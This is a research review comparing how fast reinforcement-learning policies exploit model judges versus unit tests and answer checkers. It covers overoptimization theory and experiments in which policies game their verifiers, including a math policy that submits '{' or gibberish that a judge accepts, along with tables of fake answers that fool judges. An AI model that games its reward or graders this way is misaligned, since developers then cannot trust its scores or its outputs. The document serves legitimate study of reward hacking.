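# Whether model judges are overoptimized faster than unit tests and answer checks

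## The question and the terms it needs

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, something scores it, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers apply this method to large language models that have already learned to write from text, and it has produced much of those models' recent progress in mathematics and programming. The score can come from a program that compares an answer with a key or runs code against tests. It can also come from another language model that judges the response. Many researchers believe that a model in training learns to exploit a judging model sooner than it learns to exploit a program, and that the damage is greater. These are separate claims, and testing them takes some care because judging models usually differ from programs in other ways too. For example, they often score harder or vaguer tasks.

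### How a score becomes an update

The policy is the language model being trained, and the verifier is whatever turns its response into a reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for the later stages of training, coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a fixed function computes the reward. Earlier work had mostly used a reward model, which is a network trained to predict human preferences.

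A standard algorithm for this training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to one prompt. The verifier gives each response $i$ a reward $r_i$, often 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. The algorithm then converts each reward into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the group's $G$ rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. The update makes the tokens of a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The loop then repeats with new prompts. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses; *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a widely copied reasoning model, used 16. Both also penalize the policy's KL divergence from a reference model, which measures how much the policy's output distribution differs from the reference model's.

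Suppose the verifier accepts one response out of eight. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the accepted response gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If the verifier accepts six of the eight, each accepted response gets only +0.58. If it accepts all or none, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes only the KL penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives extra weight to questions that nearly all or nearly none of the responses get right, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

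The formula has no term for whether a response is actually correct, so the single accepted response gets +2.65 even if it is wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, says that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

### The kinds of verifier

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a reference answer. Some checkers require an exact string match, which would reject "0.5" if the reference answer is "1/2", while others test whether the two expressions are equivalent. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses exact string matching on one question-answering dataset and a library called Math-Verify, which tests equivalence, on mathematics problems.

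A test suite checks a response by running it. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the same work runs the policy's program against the test cases supplied with each problem and counts it correct only if it passes every case. Programmatic checkers include answer checkers, test suites, and hand-written rules such as *DeepSeek-R1*'s reward for placing the reasoning inside designated tags.

A model judge is a language model whose verdict is the reward. Some judges are given a reference answer. For trivia questions, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* gives a small Llama model the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and asks it for a YES or NO verdict. Unlike a string match, such a judge can accept "the Big Apple" when the reference answer is "New York City".

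Other judges are given only the prompt and the response. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes one as a baseline. The judge rates the response from 1 to 10, and the training code rescales the rating to between 0 and 1.

A rubric judge works from a list of criteria written for the particular prompt. Gunjal and colleagues define the reward as the weighted share of criteria met,

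$$r(x,\hat y) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j(x,\hat y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $\hat y$ the response, $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise. One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric has two essential criteria (use the right formula; recommend about 150 mEq), three important ones, such as explaining why the first correction is only partial, one optional one, and one pitfall to avoid. In training they set the weights at 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls, which makes a total of 5.3 here. A response that meets everything except the recommended dose would earn 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. In a second variant, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns a single rating, with no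 fixed sum.

Gunjal and colleagues observe that an answer check is a rubric with one criterion. A rubric also resembles a test suite, since both consist of many small checks. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) draw that comparison in *Soft-SVeRL*, with the difference that a language model, not an executable test, decides each rubric item. In their title, "soft" refers to partial credit, such as the 0.81 in the example above. The word can also describe any model judge, even one that answers only yes or no, and the belief about gaming concerns this second sense. A test suite that rewards the fraction of tests passed is soft only in the first sense, because it gives partial credit but is still a program.

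### Why the choice of verifier became a question

Researchers came to favour programs partly because they thought them hard to game. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as a reason for using rules on reasoning tasks. Dash and colleagues describe deterministic checks as "reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy". Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier method whose developers called exact match unhackable. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, an overview for practitioners, explains that a hard rule carries less risk than a neural reward model, so developers can train for longer and on more data.

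Most of what people want from a language model has no answer key. Gunjal and colleagues used a language model to help write rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts and as many scientific ones. Their stated aim was to extend reinforcement learning beyond verifiable domains. Others have since applied the method to creative writing and instruction following. Rubrics are also used where programs can check the answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that adds rubric rewards to mathematics because an answer check doesn't assess the reasoning behind the answer. The drawback, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes, is a strong dependence on the quality of the verifier.

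If judges fail, what developers should do about it depends on why. If the problem is using a model to give the verdict at all, they should keep training runs rewarded by a judge short and use unit tests or answer checks instead wherever those exist. If judges have failed only because the ones used so far were small or carelessly built, developers should use a better judge, and they should be just as suspicious of a carelessly written test suite.

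### Wrong verdicts

A verifier's false positive rate is the share of wrong responses it accepts, and its false negative rate is the share of correct responses it rejects. The share of the reward that goes to wrong responses depends on both rates and on how many responses are correct. For example, a verifier might have a false positive rate of 4% and a false negative rate of 10%. If 50 of 100 responses are correct, it accepts on average 45 correct and 2 wrong ones, so about 4% of the reward goes to wrong responses. If only 2 of 100 are correct, the same verifier accepts on average 1.8 correct and 3.9 wrong ones, so more than two thirds of the reward goes to wrong responses.

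The pattern of a verifier's errors matters as well. If a verifier accepts 4% of wrong responses at random, the policy can't learn how to get wrong responses accepted. It can learn this from a verifier with the same error rate that accepts wrong responses whenever they end with "I have double-checked this result". This false positive is exploitable only if the policy writes the sentence often enough for training to reinforce it.

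A verifier that overrates every response by the same amount does no harm under GRPO, because the advantage formula subtracts the mean score. Ranking errors, however, change the update. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measures them by selection error, the probability that the verifier gives the worse of two responses the higher score. The paper calls a verifier optimistic if its scores are above the true reward on average and pessimistic if they are below it.

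### Five meanings of "faster"

Reward hacking means earning reward through behaviour that the designer did not intend to reward. To detect it, researchers need a gold score, a more trusted measure of the same responses that is never used as the reward. Overoptimization occurs when the training reward, also called the proxy, keeps rising while the gold score stalls or falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead of human raters to provide the gold score, and trained policies against smaller ones. The gold score has to be independent of the reward, because if one answer checker supplies both, the two curves coincide by construction, however poor the checker is.

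One meaning of "faster" is an earlier onset, counted in training steps, which requires a rule for identifying onset. In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) evaluate the policy every 10 steps and count the outputs that show a given hacking pattern, are wrong by the gold checker and still win the judge's approval. Onset is the first of two consecutive evaluations at which the share of such outputs is at least 5 percentage points above its starting level. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) add a known bias to a judge so that they can compare its score with a clean one. They find the earliest step at which both the gap between the scores and the prevalence of the shortcut pass their thresholds, repeat this for 12 pairs of thresholds, and take the most frequent result. The two rules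 could easily give different onsets for the same run. A higher learning rate would also make the onset earlier, even with the same verifier.

Measuring in KL divergence removes some of that dependence on training speed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) restates the pattern that Gao and colleagues fitted, in which the gold score rises with KL divergence up to some point and then declines. "Faster" then means that the gold score peaks at a lower KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods, because for a comparable amount of optimization, reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

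"Faster" can also refer to how quickly the gap between training reward and gold score grows after it opens. Wang and colleagues distinguish this growth from its onset because a policy may find a flaw late and then exploit it in nearly every response. Other comparisons measure only how much gold score the policy has lost by the end of training, either from its own peak or relative to a control run with a trustworthy reward. Another approach is to repeat the training with different random seeds and count how many runs show any hacking.

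These measures can conflict. The table gives two invented pairs of curves, one for a policy trained against a judge and one for a policy trained against a test suite. Scores are percentages, and KL divergence is in nats.

| Step | Judge: training reward | Judge: gold score | Judge: KL | Tests: training reward | Tests: gold score | Tests: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
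| 100 | 54 | 52 | 8 | 50 | 50 | 2 |
| 200 | 60 | 50 | 14 | 58 | 58 | 5 |
| 300 | 64 | 49 | 19 | 80 | 45 | 10 |
| 400 | 66 | 48 | 23 | 95 | 25 | 16 |

If onset is the first evaluation with a gap of at least 5 points, the judge-trained policy reaches it at step 200 and the test-trained policy at step 300, so the judge looks worse. The order reverses when measured by KL divergence, with the gold score peaking at 5 nats with the tests and 8 with the judge. After onset, the gap widens by 4 points per hundred steps with the judge and 35 with the tests. The gold score ends 4 points below its peak with the judge and 33 below with the tests.

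Now suppose that nine of ten judge runs follow their curve, two of ten test-suite runs follow theirs, and the remaining runs lose nothing. The judge again looks worse by the share of runs hacked, but its average loss is 3.6 points, against 6.6 for the test suite. Someone who stopped every run at step 200 would have seen no hacking with the tests. Anyone claiming that judges fail faster therefore needs to specify the measure and the stopping point.

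### Softness and inaccuracy

Softness describes what a verifier is made of, which is separate from how often it is wrong. A model judge that only has to decide whether "0.5" matches a reference answer of "1/2" may almost never be wrong. Unit tests, however, can consistently accept a wrong program. The tests for a function that should return the largest number in a list might use only the lists [1, 2, 3] and [4, 9]. A program that returns the last element passes every time, so training a policy on these tests does not favor a correct program over this one.

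One can measure model judges, as well as unit tests and answer checks, by their precision and recall. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), a pipeline that generates tests for competition programming, measures a test suite's precision (the share of accepted programs that are correct) and recall (the share of correct programs that are accepted), largely against official verdicts from the contest sites.

There is still reason to suspect that model judges are inherently easier to exploit, because any sentence a judge reads might sway its verdict, whereas an answer checker compares only the extracted answer. But how much the judge reads is partly a design choice. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* withholds the policy's reasoning from its judge, which leaves less text to exploit. Unit tests can also be exploited if the policy can edit the test files, since it can then raise its own reward without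 involving a judge.

To isolate the effect of softness, an experimenter would train the same starting policy with each verifier, keep the prompts and settings the same, match the verifiers' false positive rates, and measure every run against a gold score independent of both verifiers. The false positive rates are hard to keep matched because they apply only to the responses they were measured on, and training changes the responses. Two verifiers that make the same number of mistakes on the starting policy's output may differ widely a few hundred steps later.

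## What theory predicts about the speed of overoptimization

The oldest quantitative results on overoptimization concern reward models rather than test suites or language-model judges. Gao and colleagues published them in 2022, when reward models were still the usual source of reward. They found their curves by trying out formulas on experimental data rather than deriving them from theory. These curves are still the most common way to quantify how fast overoptimization happens. Later work starts from the verifier's errors and derives their expected effect on training.

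### Curves for learned reward models

Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters. For each pair of responses, they recorded the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They collected 100,000 of these comparisons, held out a tenth, and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Because the gold model is also learned, the experiment can't detect a flaw that it shares with the proxies.

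Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and its starting point, and shift the gold score $R$ so that it starts at zero. The fitted curves are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ determines the early rise, and $\beta$ determines how strongly further optimization counteracts it. Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then accurately predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right near the start of training.

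The gold score peaks where the derivative is zero. For best-of-n that means $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$, which gives $d^* = \alpha / 2\beta$. For reinforcement learning it means $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0$, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the reinforcement-learning peak is at $d \approx 2.7$, a KL divergence of about 7.4 nats. With $\beta = 0.25$, it is at $d \approx 20$, or about 400 nats. The same halving of $\beta$ moves the best-of-n peak only from $d = 1$ to $d = 2$. Under either formula, "faster" means a larger $\beta$ relative to $\alpha$. The peak's position depends only on this ratio, so the units of the gold score don't affect it. Because the reinforcement-learning peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, a small error in $\beta$ can change the estimate a lot. A fitted $\beta$ of 0.275 instead of 0.25 would put the peak at about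 14 instead of 20.

In the reinforcement-learning runs, a single $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size, and only $\beta$ differed between them. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons led to higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Enlarging the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked. These results tie the speed of overoptimization to the quality of the proxy, but every proxy was a neural network, so the experiment can't separate the effect of softness from that of poor quality.

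Nobody appears to have fitted these curves to a programmatic checker and a model judge on the same task. That would require gold scores at many values of KL divergence for both verifiers, which training reports rarely include. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, gives three such points for one GRPO run. As the KL divergence rose from 0.0009 to 0.0073, the training reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 and accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. The reinforcement-learning curve cannot reproduce that decline with any positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$, because it rises until at least $d = 1/e$, a KL divergence of about 0.14 nats. Either the formula fails this early in training, or the logged KL divergence is a per-token average and not comparable with the one in the formula.

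### The information behind the reward

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* replaces the fitted $\beta$ with something closer to a cause. Its model treats alignment as picking a good response from a large pool whose gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Whoever picks has $M$ pairwise comparisons to learn from and may move at most a KL divergence of $K$ from the starting policy. If $p$ is the chance that a response in the pool suits the current prompt, the gain in gold score can't exceed

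$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

While $K$ is small, the ceiling grows like $d = \sqrt{K}$, consistent with the early rise that Gao and colleagues saw. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the ceiling, no matter how well someone fits the proxy. More data raises it slowly. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data ceiling by only 37%.

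The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. When the comparisons contained no noise, the best gold score at each data size closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, with $R^2$ between 0.97 and 0.99. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fit almost as well. The optimization methods were best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Because the experiments did not train a policy, they did not directly measure how fast overoptimization occurs during training.

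The bound limits the gain but doesn't imply that the gold score falls afterwards. It also doesn't apply directly to a test suite, because nobody fits test suites to comparisons. But a test suite, like any reward, can support only as much optimization as its information about the gold score allows. *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a paper on rubric rewards, argues that where a reward is informative matters more than how informative it is on average. Optimization moves the policy toward the highest-scoring responses, so the proxy has to be accurate there. A judge that perfectly separates terrible answers from mediocre ones can have high overall accuracy and still push the policy in the wrong direction among the best ones.

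### Random errors and the index J

Noise alone doesn't make a gold score decline. Gao and colleagues show this for a training reward equal to the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Each unit of training reward then brings, on average, a fixed fraction of a unit of gold score:

$$\frac{\text{Var(gold)}}{\text{Var(gold)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent progress is real, no matter how far optimization goes. The declines in their experiments must have come from noise with a differently shaped distribution or from errors that depend on the response.

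A similar result holds for verifiers that answer yes or no. Let $r^*$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and suppose that the verifier errs at random, with false positive rate $f$ and false negative rate $m$. The expected reward is

$$f + (1 - f - m)\, r^* = f + J r^*$$

GRPO removes the constant $f$ when it subtracts the group mean, which leaves a difference of $J = 1 - f - m$, known as Youden's index, between correct and wrong responses. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) predicts that under GRPO, wrong responses die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative, while at zero the policy drifts. A positive $J$ below 1 slows learning without changing where it ends. At $J = 0.5$, training should need about twice as many steps as at $J = 1$.

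Gupta and Joshi collect error rates for the formula. Answer checkers for mathematics have almost no false positives, but in the worse cases they miss 14% of correct answers, so $J = 1 - 0 - 0.14 = 0.86$. One language-model judge, measured on the competition problems of MATH-500, accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so $J = 1 - 0.336 - 0.162 = 0.50$. These two values of $J$ come from different studies, but the study that measured the judge also tested a rule-based checker, which accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, so $J = 0.90$.

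The judge's signal is thus a little under 60% as strong as the checker's before GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. That division makes the comparison depend on difficulty. In a large group, the average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/\sigma_r$, where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the rewards:

| Share of correct responses | Answer checker ($J = 0.86$) | Model judge ($J = 0.50$) | Ratio |
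|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.74 | 1.02 | 1.7 |
| 2% | 6.6 | 1.06 | 6.3 |

On the hard prompts, the checker accepts almost no responses, so each acceptance gives a strong training signal. The judge accepts about a third of all responses, which makes the few correct ones hard to distinguish from the false positives. A policy could therefore learn six times more slowly from the judge without exploiting it. Someone who compared only final accuracy on hard problems might easily mistake this slower learning for hacking.

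Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems, with five runs per setting. They treated the unit tests' verdicts as correct and randomly flipped some of them before computing the reward. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of validation problems on its first attempt. After 1,410 steps, it solved 20.8% with clean rewards, 18.6% at $J = 0.7$, 13.4% at $J = 0$ and 0.16% at $J = -0.1$. At $J = 0.3$, it solved 16.0% when every error was a false negative and 14.6% when every error was a false positive. As the theory predicts, accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. The noisy runs with positive $J$ had not caught up with the clean runs when training stopped, so it remains a conjecture that they reach the same endpoint.

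There is some evidence against it. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports similar experiments on grade-school mathematics, with two smaller Qwen models and a varying number of responses per prompt. More computation did not close the accuracy gap, and false negatives did more harm than false positives, the reverse of the result on the Python problems. In theory, a KL penalty can produce a lasting gap. In Rad and colleagues' equations, the penalty creates a balance point that depends on $J$, so a noisier verifier leaves the policy with a larger share of wrong responses.

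The prediction has held for naturally occurring errors as well as for artificial random flips. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines weak test suites that accept some wrong programs but still separate right from wrong on average, so $J$ is positive. Training did not amplify the wrongly accepted programs in any of the study's three model families.

### Errors that the policy can trigger

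The formula for $J$ assumes that every wrong response has the same chance of acceptance, so the policy has nothing to exploit. The verifier that accepts wrong responses ending in "I have double-checked this result" breaks that assumption. If 4% of the policy's wrong responses end that way and the verifier accepts every correct response, $J$ is 0.96 and learning should be nearly perfect. If training raises the 4% to 90%, $J$ falls to 0.10 even though the verifier hasn't changed. Measuring $J$ before training would not have predicted this drop.

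In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted flaws of this kind in an exact checker for sums of decimal numbers. Random errors delayed learning, as the $J$ result predicts. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy rose and then stalled below the level of clean training. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write imitation code with an invented output, and accuracy collapsed to near zero. They also tested a checker that accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one, and a version that accepted only those on one side of it. The one-sided version accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but trained a worse policy. Neither the initial false positive rate nor $J$ predicted these outcomes. All of the flawed verifiers were programs, although accepting responses that contain a particular word imitates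 a known weakness of model judges.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give the most explicit theory of this process. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response, and they divide responses into correct ones ($G$), wrong ones that the verifier accepts, which they call hacks ($H$), and rejected ones ($N$). Let $a$ be the share of all responses that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of hacks among those. Accuracy is then $a(1-q)$. Training pushes $a$ up but does nothing directly about $q$, since a hack and a correct response earn the same reward. Suppose that $a = 0.6$ and $q = 0.3$, for an accuracy of 42%. If acceptance rises to 0.7 while the hacked share rises to 0.35, accuracy improves to 45.5%. If the hacked share rises to 0.45 instead, accuracy drops to 38.5% with exactly the same training reward. In general, accuracy falls while

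$$a\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot a$$

where the dots denote rates of change during training.

What makes $q$ grow? For each group, let $\bar s$ be the direction in which to move the policy's parameters so as to raise the log-probability of that group fastest. The log-odds of a hack against a correct response, $z = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, then change at the rate

$$\dot z = a(1-a)\left[(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)^\top(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G\rVert^2\right]$$

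The term with $q$ is "hack bias". It is never negative, and it grows with the hacked share because hacks that are already common contribute more to the update. The other term, "leakage", measures whether the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses. For example, a policy that learns to state its final answer clearly and confidently might produce more correct answers but also get more wrong answers past a judge. Leakage can be positive or negative, and hacking recedes if it is negative enough.

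The starting policy therefore matters even when the verifier stays the same. In simulations with a simple policy, Moya and colleagues varied only the initial hacked share. At 10%, accuracy and training reward both rose. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. The $J$ result can't account for those declines, because a verifier without false negatives has $J = 1 - f$, which is never below zero.

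Their experiment with a language model used Qwen2-0.5B and a task of replacing each digit in a sequence according to given rules. A response was correct only if every digit was right, but the verifier, a few lines of program logic, checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so copying the hint was a hack. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses, and then ran 20 rounds of GRPO. On test prompts, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the final policy's responses, but only 2.2% were correct. Hacking was about as easy as it could be, because the exploit was in both the prompt and the earlier training data. The experiment shows that a program can fail badly as a verifier, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

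### Feedback that cannot tell a hack from a correct answer

Moya and colleagues prove that, without other knowledge of correctness, it is impossible in general to detect hacking from the training data, including the responses, rewards, gradients and shape of the curves. Two worlds can have the same verifier and the same policy, even though every accepted response is correct in one and some are hacks in the other. The rewards are the same in both, so the updates are too, and the complete training records have the same distribution. Any alarm based on these records therefore goes off at the same rate in both worlds.

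Knowing that some hacks exist doesn't help to identify them, because the two worlds can also differ in which accepted response is wrong. For the same reason, no correction based only on the record, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer hacks without also losing correct responses. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier.

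These are worst-case results. In practice, developers can add information from outside the record, for example by reading an accepted response and finding it empty. Moya and colleagues add such information through audits, which reveal whether an accepted response is correct. Their correction pushes the policy away from the hacks found in audits, after removing the part of the push that would change how fast acceptance grows. In the digit task, it brought accuracy to 97.2% when every accepted response was audited and to 95.2% when a quarter were. The proofs apply equally to model judges and to programs, so a smooth reward curve from a test suite is no more reassuring than one from a judge.

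### Where softness could enter

None of these formulas has a term for whether the verifier is a model or a program. This difference can affect the outcome only through quantities that appear in the formulas, such as the false positive rate, the initial share of hacks and the leakage.

The type of grader most clearly affects the speed of overoptimization through the direction of its errors. A policy can't earn reward from a correct answer that the checker rejects, so an answer checker that errs almost entirely by rejecting correct answers should slow learning but offer little to hack. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports this pattern for rule-based checkers in mathematics and finds model judges more open to hacking, despite their higher accuracy on fixed data. Not all programs share this pattern, however. Test suites mostly err by accepting wrong solutions, as Gupta and Joshi point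 out, and some models err by rejecting correct ones. They cite AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics that accepts only 2.0% of wrong responses and rejects 39.2% of correct ones. Its $J$ is 0.59, not far from the 0.50 of the judge in the earlier example, but it leaves a policy much less to exploit.

In the theory's terms, a judge that can be swayed by wording and tone would make more hacks available to the policy, and might add leakage if the habits that improve answers also make wrong answers more persuasive. This is plausible, but testing it would require measuring $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_G$ for a judge and a program on the same task, and nobody seems to have done that. With either kind of verifier, the training reward can exceed accuracy by more on harder tasks, because with yes-or-no rewards the gap is at most one minus accuracy.

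Gupta and Joshi say the field's largest gap is the lack of a theory of exploitable errors under group-relative updates. Moya and colleagues fill part of this gap, but they analyze idealized gradient ascent without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Their analysis also gives only the current direction of change, not the step at which hacking will begin, so it can't be used to predict whether a judge or a test suite will be hacked first, even given both error rates.

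## Mathematics policies trained on answer checks and on model judges

Mathematics problems with known answers allow a direct comparison of verifiers, because a program and a language model can grade the same response. Two studies kept the task and the starting policy the same and changed only the reward. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues gave their judges the reference answer and used them as a backup for an answer checker. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) gave the judges no reference answer. Policies exploited judges in both studies, but only one of the four judges that Huang and colleagues used in training failed, and its accuracy before training did not predict this.

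### A judge as backup for an answer checker

Huang and colleagues measured how often answer checkers reject a correct answer because of its form, such as 45° when the reference answer is π/4. They used responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and correctness labels from GPT-4o. Answers accepted by the Math-Verify library were correct at least about 99% of the time. The library accepted 95% of the correct answers on the MATH dataset but only 88% on the harder Skywork-OR1 dataset.

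To recover the missed answers, the researchers built a hybrid verifier. Math-Verify grades each response first, and any response it accepts earns the reward. A model judge compares only the rejected answers with the reference, and its verdict determines their reward.

Let $f_c$ and $m_c$ be the checker's false positive and false negative rates, and let $f_j$ and $m_j$ be the judge's rates on the answers that the checker rejects. The hybrid's rates are then

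$$f = f_c + (1-f_c)\,f_j, \qquad m = m_c\, m_j$$

On the DeepScaleR dataset, the checker missed 6.5% of correct answers. An untrained judge missed half of those, so the hybrid missed about 3.2%. However, the hybrid's false positive rate is nearly the same as the judge's, because the checker's false positive rate $f_c$ is close to zero. A meaningless answer always fails the checker and goes on to the judge, so the checker doesn't protect the judge from exploitation.

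The experiment therefore compares a checker with the same checker plus a judge, so it can't show how training would go with the judge alone. On its own, the untrained judge rejected 23% of correct answers on DeepScaleR, which would probably have slowed learning even without any hacking.

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with no earlier reinforcement learning. It trained on DeepScaleR using GRPO, with eight responses per problem and no KL penalty. Before training, it averaged 41.0% on six mathematics benchmarks. The table shows one run per verifier, with the verifier's precision and recall before training and the policy's best benchmark average.

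| Verifier | Judge on rejected answers (precision / recall, %) | Complete verifier (precision / recall, %) | Best average (%) | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | – | 99.5 / 93.5 | 55.0 | No |
| + untrained judge, 1.5B | 70 / 50 | 98.6 / 96.8 | 57.3 | No |
| + R1-Distill-Verifier, 1.5B | 69 / 58 | 98.3 / 97.3 | 55.6 | Yes |
| + general-verifier, 1.5B | 90 / 80 | 99.4 / 98.7 | 57.0 | No |
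| + xVerify, 3B | 84 / 65 | 99.2 / 97.7 | Not reported | No |

The untrained judge is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small general-purpose reasoning model. The other three judges had extra training for grading answers. Adding the untrained judge raised the best average by 2.3 points and lengthened training by about a quarter. In most of these runs, a model judge did more good than harm, because the checker missed some correct answers and this also hurt training.

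### The judge that failed

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the untrained judge to produce R1-Distill-Verifier. To detect hacking, they sampled 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o, itself a language model, grade the policy's answers. Near step 450, the training reward rose sharply and diverged from GPT-4o's score, which fell steeply toward the end of the run. Benchmark accuracy also collapsed. The 55.6% in the table comes from the run's best checkpoint, so it doesn't reflect that collapse.

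The policy had stopped solving problems and mostly submitted either a single symbol such as "{" or a long string of random characters. In one case, the problem was to add 1/10, 2/20 and 3/30, the reference answer was 0.3, and the policy answered "{". In its written reasoning, the judge treated this as a set containing 0.3, a number it had in effect copied from the reference, and concluded that the set was equivalent to the number.

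The same judge failed on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, the training reward diverged from GPT-4o's score near step 400. The best benchmark averages were 58.7% with the checker alone, 60.6% with general-verifier as the backup judge and 55.5% with R1-Distill-Verifier. On WebInstruct-Verified, which includes physics and finance questions, the two scores diverged near step 200, and the gap reached about 0.2. Before this training, the policy scored 36.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It scored 41.4% after training with the checker, 45.0% with general-verifier and 35.9% with R1-Distill-Verifier.

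The exploit thus began earliest on the dataset where the checker recognized the fewest correct answers, only 47%. Having less reward available without the exploit may have increased the incentive to use it, but the subject matter also changed. All three failures involve the same judge, so they are better evidence that its flaw persists than that such flaws are common.

### Why accuracy gave no warning

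Fine-tuning had made the judge more accurate on ordinary answers, but this didn't prevent the failure. Huang and colleagues trained it on about 20,000 of its own judgements, keeping only those that agreed with GPT-4o. Across four datasets, its average precision on answers that the checker had rejected rose from 68% to 73%, and its recall from 49% to 62%. On DeepScaleR itself, only recall improved. Fine-tuning may not account for all of the change, because only the fine-tuned judge's prompt included the original problem.

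Ordinary answers contain few symbols or strings of gibberish, so testing a judge on them doesn't show much about how it handles such text. Huang and colleagues therefore submitted 13 kinds of fake answer to each judge for 471 problems. The table shows the percentage of fake answers that the judges accepted, for three of the kinds and on average across all 13. A "fake explanation" asserts that the answer is correct and offers an empty justification.

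| Judge | Empty symbols | Gibberish | Fake explanation | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge, 1.5B | 23.6 | 20.8 | 25.5 | 12.3 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier, 1.5B | 29.5 | 10.6 | 27.6 | 18.8 |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | 5.9 | 18.1 | 28.5 | 7.7 |
| xVerify, 0.5B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| xVerify, 3B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 44.4 | 5.5 | 77.9 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 72B | 18.9 | 5.1 | 37.8 | 12.0 |
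| Qwen2.5, 72B | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

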